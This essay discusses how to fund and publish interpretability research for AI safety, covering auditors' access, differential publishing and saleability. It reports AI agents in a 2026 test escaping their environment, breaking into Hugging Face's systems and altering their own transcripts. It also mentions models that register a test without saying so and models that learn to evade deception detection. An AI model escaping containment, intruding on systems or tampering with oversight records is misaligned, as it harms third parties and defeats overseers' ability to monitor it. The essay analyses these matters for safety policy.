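AT&T's free patents had almost no effect on the telephone industry because outside firms had no customers. Military orders, by contrast, helped keep the early laser industry going. Safety-motivated interpretability also needs reliable customers, and the obvious candidates are auditors, outside evaluators and regulators.

One case from 2026 suggests that people who investigate AI incidents don't yet make much use of interpretability. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic", and found none. OpenAI's own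 report didn't contain them either.

The investigators relied on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked for ways to alter these transcripts, and METR found successful small-scale alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Looking inside the model would have been especially valuable here, but METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Interpretability tools may not have been ready anyway, since Nanda and colleagues had written seven months earlier that most techniques struggle with large models that act as agents and reason at length.

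People inside AI companies already use interpretability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. A closer reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the activity. Anthropic used the method before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a separate test, AI agents equipped with the method could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. The teams that solved Anthropic's earlier auditing exercise could search the training data.

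Outside auditors have had less to work with. METR's staff reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report using only the report itself (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR expects future reviews to have different terms. A reviewer who sees only a report has no use for a tool that reads a model's internals, so demand for such tools depends on auditors having access to the model.

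OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover conflicts of interest. These rules matter for Goodfire, which OpenAI had considered buying for more than $5 billion, because an assessor that might become a subsidiary has a strong reason to soften its criticism.

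A funder could pay for auditors' salaries, for training in these methods, or for turning research tools into ones that people who didn't build them can use. Raising demand this way is better than narrowing the research in one respect, because it adds safety uses without giving up general findings. In the model of relevance and demand, tripling the demand from safety raises safety's share of the uses as much as tripling a finding's relevance to safety would. But the other uses remain, so a funder who mainly fears them gains less than the larger share suggests.

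Auditors are also expensive, and they need the cooperation of the companies they audit. A regulator could require companies to give auditors access, but a compulsory test gives companies a reason to train their models to pass it. Hobbhahn and Chan worry that even without a regulator, a model may learn to evade detection without becoming honest if developers train it against every published method of detecting deception. They suggest keeping some tests in reserve, which would give the first user a tool that the rest of the field can't check.

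### Limiting or delaying publication

Hobbhahn and Chan start from the case for publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, and they can't build on work they haven't seen. Publishing also helps newcomers find jobs and exposes weak results to criticism. The case against publishing is that most readers of machine-learning papers care more about capabilities than alignment, and nobody can take a finding back once it is online.

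Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommend *differential publishing*. Authors would first show a potentially dangerous result to a few trusted people. Safer work could go on a forum for alignment researchers, then into a public paper, and finally to a large conference. A handful of findings probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so having published five harmless results gives an author little evidence that the sixth will be harmless too.

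Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would go further. He supports interpretability research but sees danger in its success. He thinks researchers who come to understand AI well enough to advance capabilities significantly should keep that understanding private, even though this would hinder research. His ideal is a large community whose members share results freely with one another and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

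Others think researchers should make this decision earlier, when they choose what to work on. Stephen Casper told Hobbhahn and Chan that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Nanda agreed that choosing what to research matters more than choosing what to publish, and opposed secrecy in a field that needed to grow. Nanda also thought newcomers worried about this far too much.

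Anthropic decides case by case which research to publish, according to Chris Olah, a co-founder who built up its interpretability research. He said in 2023 that the company treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and has a formal review for difficult cases. Olah thought discussing in detail what counts as safe would be irresponsible, which is understandable but leaves outsiders unable to judge how well the policy works.

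The earlier evidence on access suggests that secrecy would prevent some uses without redirecting them. A funder can compare what it loses with what it prevents. If one capabilities use does h times as much harm as one safety use does good, holding a finding back is worthwhile when:

h > safety uses lost ÷ capabilities uses prevented

Suppose publishing an independent group's finding would lead to 40 safety uses and 60 capabilities uses, while sharing it only with trusted people would lead to 30 safety uses and 20 capabilities uses. Restricting it would lose 10 safety uses and prevent 40 capabilities uses, so the group should restrict it if h is above 0.25.

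Now suppose an AI company makes the same finding, and its own engineers and their products account for 50 of the 60 capabilities uses. Those engineers will hear about the finding anyway, so withholding it still loses 10 safety uses but prevents only 10 capabilities uses. Withholding is then worthwhile only if h is above 1. The 1956 settlement gives some support to this reasoning, because the large companies that already had access to Bell's patents didn't change their behaviour when everybody else got it. Most of the new users were small. In AI safety, the people without access would include students, small laboratories and outside auditors. A company that keeps its interpretability results to itself may be protecting its lead more than the public, even if it intends otherwise.

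A delay is easier to defend than permanent secrecy, because the author can still publish later. It can also give safety researchers time to use a result first, and six months is a useful head start when uses follow within months. But someone else may find the same thing in the meantime, as Temin and Baltimore both found reverse transcriptase.

### When a safety use also sells the model

A funder may do better to care about the order in which technologies arrive than about the share of uses that go to safety. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors proposed a principle based on this order, called *differential technology development*. A government or funder that follows it tries to delay technologies that increase risk and bring forward those that reduce it, such as safety features, defences and less dangerous substitutes. Supporting low-emission energy is one example.

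A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post defended publication in similar terms, arguing that so many more people work on capabilities than on interpretability that even a widely used finding should help interpretability relatively more. Suppose safety research makes 10 units of progress a year and capabilities research makes 1,000, and publishing a finding adds 5 units a year to safety and 20 to capabilities. Only 20% of the added progress goes to safety, but safety research is now 50% faster and capabilities research 2% faster. If dangerous models were ten years away and the methods to control them were 15 years away, the models would arrive about ten weeks sooner and the methods five years sooner.

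These invented numbers are favorable to safety. If Bushnaq is right that understanding helps both fields about equally, the same finding might speed up both by half. The models would then arrive in under seven years and the methods in ten, still more than three years too late.

A safety use can also speed up capabilities by making a model easier to sell, which gives the company more money to spend on the next one. Casper cites *reinforcement learning from human feedback* as an example of alignment research with large effects. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones those people prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, and it helped to turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Researchers have argued ever since about whether that was good overall.

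Whether saleability is a harm depends partly on how much the use of the model grows:

expected accidents = number of uses × chance of an accident per use

If a safety method halves the chance of an accident but makes the model so attractive that people use it three times as much, accidents rise by half. If use grows by only a fifth, accidents fall by 40%. James Payor, another commenter, describes interpretability as creating "slack" that capabilities research then uses up, and the first case is an example.

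The calculation also depends on what the company would have done without the method. If only fear of an accident was keeping a dangerous model off the market, a method that calms the fear without removing the danger does harm. If the company was going to sell the model anyway, customers' demand for a safer one may be the best hope of getting the method adopted. Google put misuse probes into Gemini even though no law required it. Companies also tend to maintain and improve what they use every day, so safety researchers may get back a cheaper and more reliable tool, as Bell did when makers of pocket radios learned to mass-produce transistors.

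Companies are mostly rewarded for fixing faults that their customers can see. Customers notice flattery and invented facts, so developers have good commercial reasons to use interpretability against both, even without charitable funding. But customers would see no fault in a model that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. A funder who wants somebody to look for that fault will probably have to pay for both the research and the auditors who use it.
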